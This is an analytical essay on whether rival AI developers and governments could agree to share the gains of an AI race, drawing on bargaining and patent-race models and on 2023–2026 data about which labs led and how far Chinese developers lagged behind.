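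Better private forecasts always reduce sharing. People who privately expect another good year are more tempted to leave the arrangement. In the simplest version of the model, nobody can identify them, so the arrangement has to require less from all high earners to keep these few from leaving. Better public forecasts reduce sharing if private forecasts are poor, but increase it if private forecasts are good enough.

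For example, suppose a high earner has a private forecast that is right 90% of the time and predicts another good year. A public forecast that is right 80% of the time raises her confidence to 97% if it agrees and lowers it to 69% if it disagrees. Good public news makes her only slightly less willing to share, because she was already confident, but bad public news makes her much more willing. In one of Denderski and Stoltenberg's examples, the two effects cancel out when private forecasts are right 70% of the time, and public information helps when they are more accurate than that.

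They also fitted the model to data on how 70 countries share economic risks. They found that risk sharing would improve ten times as much if countries disclosed what they privately knew about their own economies as it would if the International Monetary Fund made better forecasts. Openness may also help AI rivals if each similarly knows far more about its own laboratories than the other does. But the comparison is seriously limited because in this model someone who is rich this year may be poor next year, whereas the winner of an AI race might never need the loser's help. The result therefore applies better while the lead can still change hands than at the end of the race.

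### Should developers publish capability evaluations?

A capability evaluation, which tests what an AI system can do, can reveal both a danger and a lead. If a system can do AI research without human help, that is a warning that people could lose control of it and a sign that its owner may be about to pull ahead. Publishing the result could make a safety agreement more attractive to both sides but a sharing agreement less attractive to whichever side is ahead.

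This is a weak argument for secrecy. Each side has strong private reasons to find out who is ahead, so an agreement to remain ignorant would be hard to keep. Rivals who each believe they are winning may even want to make the answer public. Hirshleifer compared this to horse racing. Suppose a race costs $100 to stage and society gains only $5 from knowing which horse is fastest. An owner who expects to win $90 by betting on his horse would not stage the race alone, but several such owners would stage it together. AI developers might likewise pay for public comparisons because each expects to rank first.

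Published scores may also be less informative to rivals than they seem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI capabilities can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that current assessments are imprecise. They expect different parties to draw different conclusions about the balance of power, so two governments could see the same scores and still estimate different odds of leading.

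A deal also needs some openness to work. Moorhouse argues in the Forethought paper that each side can punish the other's small violations only if both can observe each other's resources and strategic capabilities. Finke adds that even a clearly defined condition is of limited use unless the parties can produce evidence they all trust. Rivals who hid their capabilities to preserve the veil would have trouble checking whether anyone was keeping the agreement.

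The parties could publish less detail before signing, for instance by having inspectors report only whether a system had crossed an agreed danger threshold. That would still reveal something about who was ahead, but less than a full set of scores would. Moorhouse hopes that advanced AI will let the parties check compliance without revealing compromising information, though such methods would be new and largely untested when the parties first needed them.

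Settling the shares before exchanging detailed evaluations would be safer. Learning who was ahead would then not change what each side had promised, although it could still change whether the leader kept its promise.

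## How uncertain AI leadership has been from 2023 to 2026

A deal's value depends on each side's chance of winning, which Moorhouse's model takes as given. The record since 2023 gives some idea of that chance. The leading AI companies have been so close that small changes in how people test their models can reverse their ranking. Chinese developers have stayed behind American ones, usually by five to nine months.

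### Which company has led

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from over 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each AI model. Epoch AI, the research organisation that produces the index, reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days of progress.

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out on March 14, 2023 and led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the lead, including Claude 3 Opus, and the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. Turnover has been just as fast on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The average leader there keeps first place for about 35 days, according to the website Aigazine.

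These figures make leadership look more changeable than it was, because the model that took the lead often came from the company that already held it. The table groups Epoch's data by company, starting in June 2024.

| Company in first place | From | Length of lead | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 days | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 194 days | o1-mini, o1 |
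| Google | March 2025 | 22 days | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 days | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 days | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | at least six months | GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro |

Between September 2024 and mid-June 2026, OpenAI was in first place for all but 45 days, or about 93% of the time. Anyone negotiating a deal in those months could reasonably have called it the favourite.

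But OpenAI's leads were often tiny. On February 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released models that scored 155.6 and 155.9, respectively. If OpenAI had not released its model that day, Anthropic would have led for the next four weeks. In June the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place on Epoch's index, with 161 points to 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch's later figures put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks and models, and its margin of error for both models runs from about 158 to about 170, so these scores can't establish which company was really ahead.

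The top models on the index were still close in the autumn. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 164, a gap of about seven weeks. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, had the two models tied. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, published in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the newer GPT-6.2 Astra first on tests of valuable professional work, but they too thought it was bad at software engineering. Who leads therefore depends on which skills will decide the race. If AI that can do AI research will decide it, software skills may matter more than mathematical ones.

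Some well-funded companies were much further behind. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about three points below the leading model, a gap of roughly three months of progress. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta, released the same month, was nine points behind, or nearly eight months. For the moment, most of the uncertainty is about OpenAI, Anthropic and perhaps Google.

### How far China is behind the United States

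One way to measure China's lag is to take a leading Chinese model and find how much earlier an American model first reached the same score. The table does this with Epoch's scores and release dates.

| Chinese model | Release | Score | First American model to match it | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 142.0 | o1, December 2024 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |
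| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.6 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | April 2026 | 149.7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.0 |

The lag rose and fell over that year without clearly shrinking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran its own tests on DeepSeek-V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the frontier, which agrees well with the table. But that figure is for one company's model, and Kimi K2.6, which another Chinese developer, Moonshot, had released four days earlier, was only five months behind.

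In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model yet but still behind the leading American ones, and noted that more Chinese companies were reaching their country's frontier. In Epoch's data, first place among Chinese models passed among Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu from November 2025 to May 2026. In July 2026 CAISI found that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 had probably been the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, but that it also lagged behind the leading American models.

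News reports often give the gap between the US and China as a percentage, and by that measure it is closing fast. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October it was about 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned newspaper China Daily.

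Percentages like these are hard to convert into time. Suppose two models score 60% and 50% on a test, and their successors score 97% and 95%. The gap has shrunk from ten points to two, but possibly only because the test has few hard questions left. A small percentage gap can also correspond to a long delay. In May 2026 Qwen3.7-Max scored 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro on Epoch's index, a difference equal to about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

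The best evidence that the lag shrank is Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. Across the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). A developer can choose which results to publish, so these counts probably overstate K3's performance. Even so, a model five months behind would be unlikely to do this well, so the lag in mid-2026 may have been shorter than any in the table.

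### Chips and distillation

Chinese companies have stayed this close with far less computing power. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about seven times as much computation to train GPT-5 as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro, although the two models have nearly the same score. Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. The comparison also favors DeepSeek, which trained its model later and could use methods that others had already shown to work. Matching last year's best model takes less computing power than developing a new leading model, so this efficiency does not prove that China could take the lead with fewer chips.

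The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China for this reason, and in November 2026 it announced further limits. Some chips still reach China despite the restrictions. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips there through Malaysia. He also cites research finding that China is more exposed than the United States to a disruption in chip supply. If computing power becomes more important as AI does more of the research, the restrictions could make China's odds of leading worse than its current lag implies.

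Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice for an article that AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, used another OpenAI model to translate them, and trained one of Alibaba's models on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

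Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. American companies could widen the gap again by guarding their models more closely if the official is right, but this would achieve much less if distillation is only one factor among several.

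On either view, distillation is better for following than for overtaking, since a student model needs a stronger teacher. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have in turn built products on Chinese open models. The more each side can learn from the other's published work, the harder it will be for either to get far ahead, unless the leader stops publishing.

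### What public rankings miss

Public rankings cover only the models that companies let outsiders test, and companies often have better ones. According to Epoch's data, o3 was published in December 2024 and released in April 2025. Kimi K2 Thinking was more than ten months behind o3 if we count from December, compared with under seven if we count from April. However, the December version of o3 may have differed from the one released in April.

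A stronger case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Before its public release, selected partners were using it to find security flaws in software, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Twenty-one notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the pre-Mythos monthly record. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic had made about half a year's normal progress in two months, though it leaves open whether the jump was temporary. OpenAI held first place on Epoch's index throughout April, so its long run at the top may include weeks when Anthropic had the more capable model.

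Companies can also lead in how fast they improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation.

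Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the data. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, which might mean Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals. But METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others.

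If one company improved twice as fast as its rivals for a year, it would gain a year of progress on them at the old rate, about seven times the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. But OpenAI and Google may have sped up as much as Anthropic, which would leave the order unchanged. METR's study covered only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether they did.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The redactions are weak evidence of a lead, because a company might make them either because it believes it is ahead or only to protect its methods.

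Anthropic's public statements were also more cautious than its private ones. In a document released in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anyone relying on the public version would have slightly underestimated Anthropic's pace.

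In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Someone looking only at released models could still believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

Even the tests of released models are becoming less useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's offices. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index. A company whose models were slightly worse on benchmarks but much better at such work might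 be the real leader.

### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters usually answer narrower questions than a negotiator would ask, though they might know something that the rankings do not show. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, tracked a prediction that a Chinese model would reach first place on LMArena. At its last update before the 2026 edition, Chinese models had reached the top five but not first place. Even if the prediction had come true, it would have meant little for a deal, since the average model loses first place after about five weeks. A prediction market on next month's leaderboard would have the same weakness.

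Forecasters have predicted the pace of AI progress poorly, and that pace affects how long any lead will last. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. The result also put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario that many people had considered extreme. If well-informed specialists misjudged the pace at one company by this much, forecasts of how several companies will rank don't deserve much trust.

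### From a lead today to the odds of winning

A lead matters more if the race will end soon. Suppose the gap between two rivals changes at random, and the change over a year has a standard deviation of three months. The table shows the chance that the rival now behind will be ahead when the race ends. These are illustrative calculations, not forecasts.

| Gap today | Typical change in a year | Chance for the side behind if the race ends in one year | If it ends in four years |
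|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 3 months | 30% | 39% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2% | 16% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 16% | 31% |

The first row resembles OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, and the other two resemble the United States and China. China's chance ranges from 2% to 31%, depending on how long the race will last and how much the gap can change, and nobody knows either number. The lags in Epoch's data changed by as much as three and a half months within a year, but part of that was probably noise in the scores.

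Real gaps do not change purely at random. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader should pull away, and the table's chances for whoever is behind are too high. Distillation keeps followers close but does little to help them pass the leader. A sudden advance like Mythos, an interruption in chip supplies or a theft of model weights could reverse the order in ways that past changes in the gap would not predict.

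The country that finishes the race first may also not dominate afterwards. In Sytsma's simulations, which covered head starts as long as the current American lead, the leader became overwhelmingly richer in only about half of the runs. As a hypothetical example, if the United States had an 85% chance of finishing first and whoever finished first had a 50% chance of lasting dominance, the United States would have a 42.5% chance of dominating and China 7.5%. In the remaining half of cases nobody would dominate, a possibility that Moorhouse's model leaves out.

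It can be much harder to predict which company will lead in AI than which country will. If three American companies each had a 30% chance of finishing first and Chinese developers had 10% between them, no company could be confident of winning, but the American government could be fairly sure that the winner would be American. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are therefore less certain about which of them will lead than Washington and Beijing are about which country will.

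The two leading companies are, at a reasonable guess, roughly equally likely to have the best model a year from now. OpenAI has the better record, but its margins have been too small to matter much, and either company could have a hidden lead. The United States is probably much more likely to lead than China. Estimates of its chances from about 70% to well over 90% seem defensible, and most of that range is still compatible with an even split in Moorhouse's model.

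There is no usable estimate for lasting dominance yet. Such dominance depends on how strongly a lead in AI reinforces itself, and METR's study is one of the few attempts to measure that from inside a company.

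## Why rivals who could gain from a deal still delay it

An outside observer might give the United States a 90% chance of winning the AI race and China 10%, but each government will decide whether to sign based on its own estimate. Both may rate their own chances so highly that their estimates add up to more than 100%. Political scientists call this mutual optimism, and if it is strong enough, no division of the gains will satisfy both sides. Even rivals who agree on the odds may delay a deal, because each hopes to get better terms by waiting.

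### When both sides expect to win

In Moorhouse's model, the two countries agree on the odds. Suppose instead that each puts its own chance of winning the 10,000 units at q. Each will then insist on at least the certainty equivalent it calculates from q. The table shows how much is left to bargain over once both have received that minimum. These figures come from changing this one assumption in Moorhouse's model and are not his own.

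| Each side's estimate of its own chance | Logarithmic utility | Square-root utility | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 4,900 | none |
| 60% | 9,498 | 2,704 | none |
| 70% | 8,738 | 116 | none |
| 80% | 6,830 | none | none |
| 90% | 2,038 | none | none |
| 95% | none | none | none |

With logarithmic utility, rivals can find a split that suits both unless each puts its chance of winning above about 92.5%. The limit falls to about 70% with square-root utility and to 50% for risk-neutral rivals. Very cautious rivals can therefore be badly overconfident and still reach a deal. Danger in the race also makes a deal easier to reach. If racing had a 20% chance of destroying the whole prize and a deal removed that danger, even risk-neutral rivals could agree as long as neither put its chance of winning a race that ended safely above 62.5%.

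The two sides need not be equally optimistic. Suppose the United States put its chance of leading at 90% and China put its own at 50%. With logarithmic utility, they would still have 5,919 units to bargain over, but with square-root utility they would have none.

### Why rivals do not correct each other

Two confident rivals often can't settle on a more realistic estimate of who would win, though it seems they should be able to by comparing what they know, since only one of them can win. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why. Suppose two states can either divide $100 or fight for all of it at a cost of $20 each. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each is certain it will win, each expects fighting to be worth $80, and no split of $100 gives both that much.

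People sometimes disagree about the odds because they are overconfident or the question is too complicated for them. But fully rational leaders with the same information should reach the same estimate, so Fearon concluded that they can disagree only if each knows something the other does not. Sharing what they know would then benefit both, since it would reveal deals they both prefer to fighting. But each also wants good terms. A weak state can get a better offer by pretending to be strong, and a strong one may hide its plans so that its opponent cannot prepare for them.

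In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning had little effect on German leaders because they knew Russia had reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight.

Before they went to war in 1904, Russia and Japan disagreed about their relative strength. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while Japan's chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50% if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces, and it knew how much its own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army's quality. They refused to make real concessions, and Japan went to war.

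AI developers have the same problem. A company can easily claim to have an excellent unreleased model, so its rivals have little reason to believe the claim. It could convince them by showing how it trained the model, but that would give away its advantage. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's report. Releasing the model would prove that it is good but also expose it to distillation.

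Public confidence is a poor guide to what leaders think. A government that privately doubted its chances would have as much reason to talk about winning as a confident one, because it would still want investment at home and concessions abroad. Leaders' private estimates matter more for a deal, but rivals have good reasons to conceal them.

### Can rational rivals knowingly disagree?

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that mutual optimism should disappear once rational opponents see that they are both ready to fight. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then agree to a contest in which the higher number wins, but each must pay a small fee to enter.

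Alice might want to play if she rolls a 4, since that beats half of the possible rolls. But Bob will reason the same way and play only if he has at least a 4, so Alice can at best tie. If both therefore decline to play with a 4, a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only a 6, and two players with a 6 would tie and lose their fees, so neither ever agrees to play. Likewise, if two governments are both willing to fight, each should suspect that it has overestimated itself.

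Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, objected that this argument assumes either side can impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. In their own model, one state makes a single offer without knowing how strong its opponent is, and the two fight if the opponent refuses. War breaks out only when the first state is confident that its opponent is weak but the opponent is actually strong.

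To adapt this to an AI race, suppose that racing would cost each side a tenth of the prize and that both are risk-neutral. A government does not know whether its rival has an 80% or a 40% chance of winning. A strong rival would accept 70% of the prize, and a weak one would accept 30%. If the government offers 70%, it is sure of a deal but keeps only 30%. If it offers 30% and considers strong and weak rivals equally likely, it gets 40% of the prize on average, so it makes the low offer. A strong rival will refuse and race, although both sides would have preferred a deal that gave the rival 80%.

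The two pairs of researchers still disagree about how much this proves. Fey and Ramsay (2011) argue in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that when either side can start a war alone, mutual optimism is neither necessary nor sufficient for war.

Slantchev and Tarar's assumption is more realistic for an AI race. Alice can prevent the dice contest by declining to play, but a government cannot stop a race by staying out of it, and it cannot make its rival sign a deal. The dice example is still useful because a rival that turns down a generous offer may know something about its own strength that justifies a better one. But it may also be bluffing, so governments cannot simply raise their offers after every refusal.

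### Waiting for events to persuade the other side

Parties can also be too optimistic about the negotiations themselves. Yildiz's *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* studies two people who divide a shrinking sum of money. Each is sure that they will make the offers from the next day on, and knows that the other is equally sure.

Suppose two people are dividing a sum worth 100 cents today, 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Whoever makes tomorrow's offer can take all 70 cents, because the other person would get nothing by refusing. If each expects to make that offer, each expects 70 cents from waiting, so 100 cents is not enough to satisfy them both today.

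Surprisingly, they agree at once if they have longer to negotiate. Suppose the sum is worth 100, 70, 49 and 34 cents on four successive days. On the third day, both would insist on waiting because each expects to take all 34 cents on the fourth. On the second day, whoever makes the offer must leave the other person 34 of the 70 cents and can keep only 36. So on the first day, each expects only 36 cents from waiting, and 100 cents is enough to give both more than that. Each knows that the other will remain stubborn, so neither expects to gain much by holding out.

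This result is less reassuring for an AI race because it applies when people are optimistic about their share of a future agreement. Yildiz notes that they may still refuse to settle if each expects to do well without the other's consent, and a rival that gained a decisive strategic advantage would not need the loser's consent.

In a second model, the parties learn from events. Yildiz (2004), in *Waiting to Persuade*, showed that optimists may then delay for a long time, because each expects events to prove it right and persuade the other side. They settle once new evidence changes their minds only slowly, even if they still disagree.

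Suppose each round of waiting costs 1% of the sum. One side thinks it will make half of all future offers, and the other thinks it will make three quarters of them. Both hold these views loosely, as if they had seen only four offers so far. Under Yildiz's equations, they settle in the sixth round, when their estimates of their own shares of future offers still add up to 111%. If they had held the same views firmly enough, they would have settled at once.

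AI companies release new models every few weeks, so a government can always hope that its rival will change its mind after the next one. In the example above, waiting five rounds costs the parties about 5% of the sum. AI rivals could lose far more, because evidence strong enough to settle who is ahead would also remove most of the reason to insure. Instead of waiting, they might agree to a deal that gives each side better terms if its own forecast comes true.

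It is unclear how often optimism actually causes delay. Many researchers have blamed it for strikes and lawsuits, but as Yildiz notes, Farber and Bazerman concluded in 1989 that optimism could not explain how often parties settled before going to arbitration.

### Holding out for better terms

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, found that parties who will deal with each other for a long time can find it harder to reach an agreement in the first place, even though people usually expect them to cooperate more easily because each has more to lose by cheating. A few extra percentage points are worth much more in a deal that will last for decades than in one that will last a year, so each side has more reason to wait for the other to give in.

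Suppose two states must choose between a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split of the gains from cooperation. For every year without a deal, each state loses the equivalent of a tenth of the total yearly gains. If they do not settle immediately, Fearon's formula gives an average delay of two years when both discount the future by 10% a year. At 5% the delay is four years, and at 1% it is 20. A low discount rate can mean either that leaders are patient or that they expect the deal to last.

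An agreement to divide the resources of the solar system might last longer than any deal ever signed, so on this argument governments would bargain very hard over it, but only if they expected it to hold. If both sides expect a deal to collapse, its terms hardly matter, and Fearon predicts that they will not negotiate seriously.

The 20-year delay depends on there being only two possible deals. In such models, states that can propose any split usually settle at once if they know how much each would lose from delay. When they do not know, there is no clear prediction. A state may still hold out to show that it can manage without a deal.

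AI rivals also have a deadline, because the chance to sign disappears once one of them has won. Deadlines can help, but negotiators often wait until the last moment. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, they made the key concessions only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the later Uruguay Round, the United States and the European Community let similar deadlines pass while they argued about farm subsidies. Unlike the trade deadlines, the date when a lead in AI would become decisive is unknown, so governments that plan to concede at the last moment might miss it.

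### Paying the favourite to sign now

In the appendix to the Forethought paper, Moorhouse also finds that if the parties always split the surplus evenly, the favourite gains by waiting and the underdog wants to settle.

In the earlier example, the favourite has an 80% chance of winning, and news will soon move that to either 70% or 90%. If the rivals sign now, the favourite gets 5,789 units and the underdog 4,211. If they wait, the favourite will get 5,308 or 6,989. With logarithmic utility, it values waiting at 6,091 units, about 300 more than it would get by signing now. The underdog will get 4,692 or 3,011, which it values at 3,759, about 450 less than it would get now.

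Moorhouse replies that the underdog can compensate the favourite for not waiting by accepting a smaller share of the future gains, so it doesn't need to find any money. In this example, if the underdog gives up another 400 units, both will be better off signing now. This is a good answer if both sides agree on the odds and on what the news will mean.

Rivals can fail to agree early if each thinks it is the favourite. Suppose each puts its own chance of leading at 80% and expects later news to convince the other that it is right about the odds. Each will then want at least 6,091 units to sign today, but there are only 10,000 to share. If the only alternative were to race without ever making a deal, each would accept as little as 1,585. Optimism can therefore delay a deal even when it is far too weak to make racing look better than every possible split.

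Side payments may also be harder to arrange among many parties. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied decisions that need everyone's consent when each party alone knows what the decision is worth to it. Under mild conditions, the chance that they approve a worthwhile decision falls towards zero as their number grows. Bringing in more countries might reduce fears about relative gains, as Snidal's work suggests, but each new member could also hold out for more.

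A country that expects to outlast its rival can decide to delay a deal, as the early Cold War shows. In a memo of June 1955, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output forever, and called this advantage "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads the memo as a decision to hold out, since Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected the Soviet Union to back down first. An American official who expects chip restrictions to weaken China could reason the same way today. China could secure an early agreement by offering the United States a larger share of the benefits, but it would have little reason to do so unless it also expected the restrictions to weaken it.

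## How splitting the prize or merging research slows a race

A sharing agreement protects the loser and also affects how rivals behave before anyone has won. A lab that must hand over half its winnings has less to gain from finishing first, so it may spend less and hurry less. Rivals could also do some of their research together, which can slow a race or speed it up, depending on the terms.

### Why rivals spend too much

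Economists have studied such contests since the 1970s, usually as races for a patent. In a model Glenn Loury published in 1979, each firm pays for its research at the start. A bigger budget gives it a better chance of success at every later moment, but only the first firm to succeed wins anything. When choosing its budget, each firm counts the whole prize as a gain and ignores its rivals' lost chance of winning it, so the firms would make more money as a group if they all spent less.

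In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption in Loury's model, so that firms paid for research for as long as the race lasted. They found that a firm spends more when it has more rivals, whereas Loury had found that it spends less. In their model, more rivals make staying in the race worth less, so a firm gains more by winning now. AI labs build data centres in advance but also pay for staff and electricity every month, so each model partly fits them.

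Pooling part of the prize reduces the reward for speed. Suppose N labs race for a prize worth V, pool a fraction s of it and divide the pool equally. The winner gets (1 − s)V + sV/N and each loser gets sV/N, so winning is worth (1 − s)V more than losing. Pooling half the prize halves this difference, however many labs there are.

A simple version of Lee and Wilde's race, with two labs and a $100 billion prize, shows how much that might matter. A lab that spends about $1.7 billion a year has roughly a 10% chance of success each year, and it must spend four times as much to double that chance. Both labs discount future money by 5% a year. These numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that the technology is safe.

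| Share of prize pooled | Average time until one lab succeeds | Each lab's yearly spending | Value of the race to each lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 years | $7.6 billion | $28.8 billion |
| Half | 4.0 years | $2.7 billion | $33.0 billion |
| Two thirds | 5.0 years | $1.7 billion | $33.3 billion |
| All | 8.9 years | $0.5 billion | $31.3 billion |

Pooling two thirds of the prize is best for the labs here. Beyond that, each lab relies too much on the other, because it gets nearly as much from the other's success as from its own. If the technology were dangerous, the labs might prefer to go slower still. Customers waiting for a safe and useful invention would want them to go faster.

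### When one lab pulls ahead

Drew Fudenberg and colleagues showed in 1983 that even a tiny lead can end a race if the follower has no way to overtake. Suppose two labs work at the same speed and each needs a year to finish, but one started a month earlier. The follower is certain to lose, so it drops out instead of wasting its money, and the leader can then slow down. But if the follower might get ahead before the leader can respond, the race goes on.

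Most research is too uncertain for a small lead to decide the race. In 1987 Christopher Harris and John Vickers, and separately Gene Grossman and Carl Shapiro, modeled races with several steps and uncertain progress. In both models the leader works harder than the follower, and the race is most intense when they are level.

The two-lab example shows the same pattern. When both labs are one step from the finish, each spends $7.6 billion a year. If one still has two steps to go, the leader spends $3.9 billion and the follower $0.9 billion. Pooling half the prize would reduce the leader's spending to $2.1 billion and the follower's to $0.3 billion. The follower would hardly be trying, because it would get part of the prize even if the leader won.

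Sharing therefore slows a race most when the rivals are close, as OpenAI and Anthropic were in autumn 2026. By the time one lab is far ahead, both may have slowed down even without an agreement to share.

Unlike the follower in Fudenberg's model, trailing AI labs have not dropped out. Meta and xAI were months behind in April 2026 but still releasing new models. A slightly worse AI model can still earn money, whereas second place in a patent race earns nothing. Distillation also makes it cheaper to catch up.

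### Doing the research together

Rivals often repeat each other's work, and a joint venture can save them the expense. Whether it also makes them do less research depends on how much each would have learned from the other without the venture.

Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin modeled this in 1988 with two firms that invest in cutting their production costs and then compete for customers. Part of what each firm discovers leaks to the other. Firms that set their research budgets together choose to do less research than they would separately if less than half leaks, because research then mostly takes customers from the rival. They choose to do more if over half leaks, since most of the effect is then to help both firms. In one numerical example, agreeing on budgets cuts research by 53% when nothing leaks and more than doubles it when everything does.

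In 1992, Morton Kamien, Eitan Muller and Israel Zang compared several kinds of joint venture. Firms that shared all their results but set their own budgets reduced their costs less than if they had worked separately, because each preferred to wait for the others' discoveries. Firms that shared their results and set their budgets together usually made the most progress, and their customers paid the lowest prices.

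That last arrangement is the best one for ordinary products, but it could be the most dangerous for AI, because labs that pooled their chips and discoveries and planned their research together might reach powerful systems sooner than any of them would alone. A joint venture meant to slow the race would need an agreed limit on its own speed. Its regular meetings could also give managers from competing labs a chance to agree on prices.

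In 1987, 14 American chipmakers, including Intel and IBM, formed a joint research consortium called SEMATECH. The US government paid about half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. In a 1996 study, Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared SEMATECH's members with other American chipmakers and estimated that joining cut members' total research spending by about 9%, or $300 million a year. They thought the most likely reason was that members no longer duplicated each other's work.

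The members may have got the same results for less money, so their lower spending does not mean that progress slowed. SEMATECH was meant to speed up American firms so that they could compete with Japanese ones. A joint AI project between American labs could likewise reduce the rivalry among them while intensifying the race with China.

### A model of three AI labs

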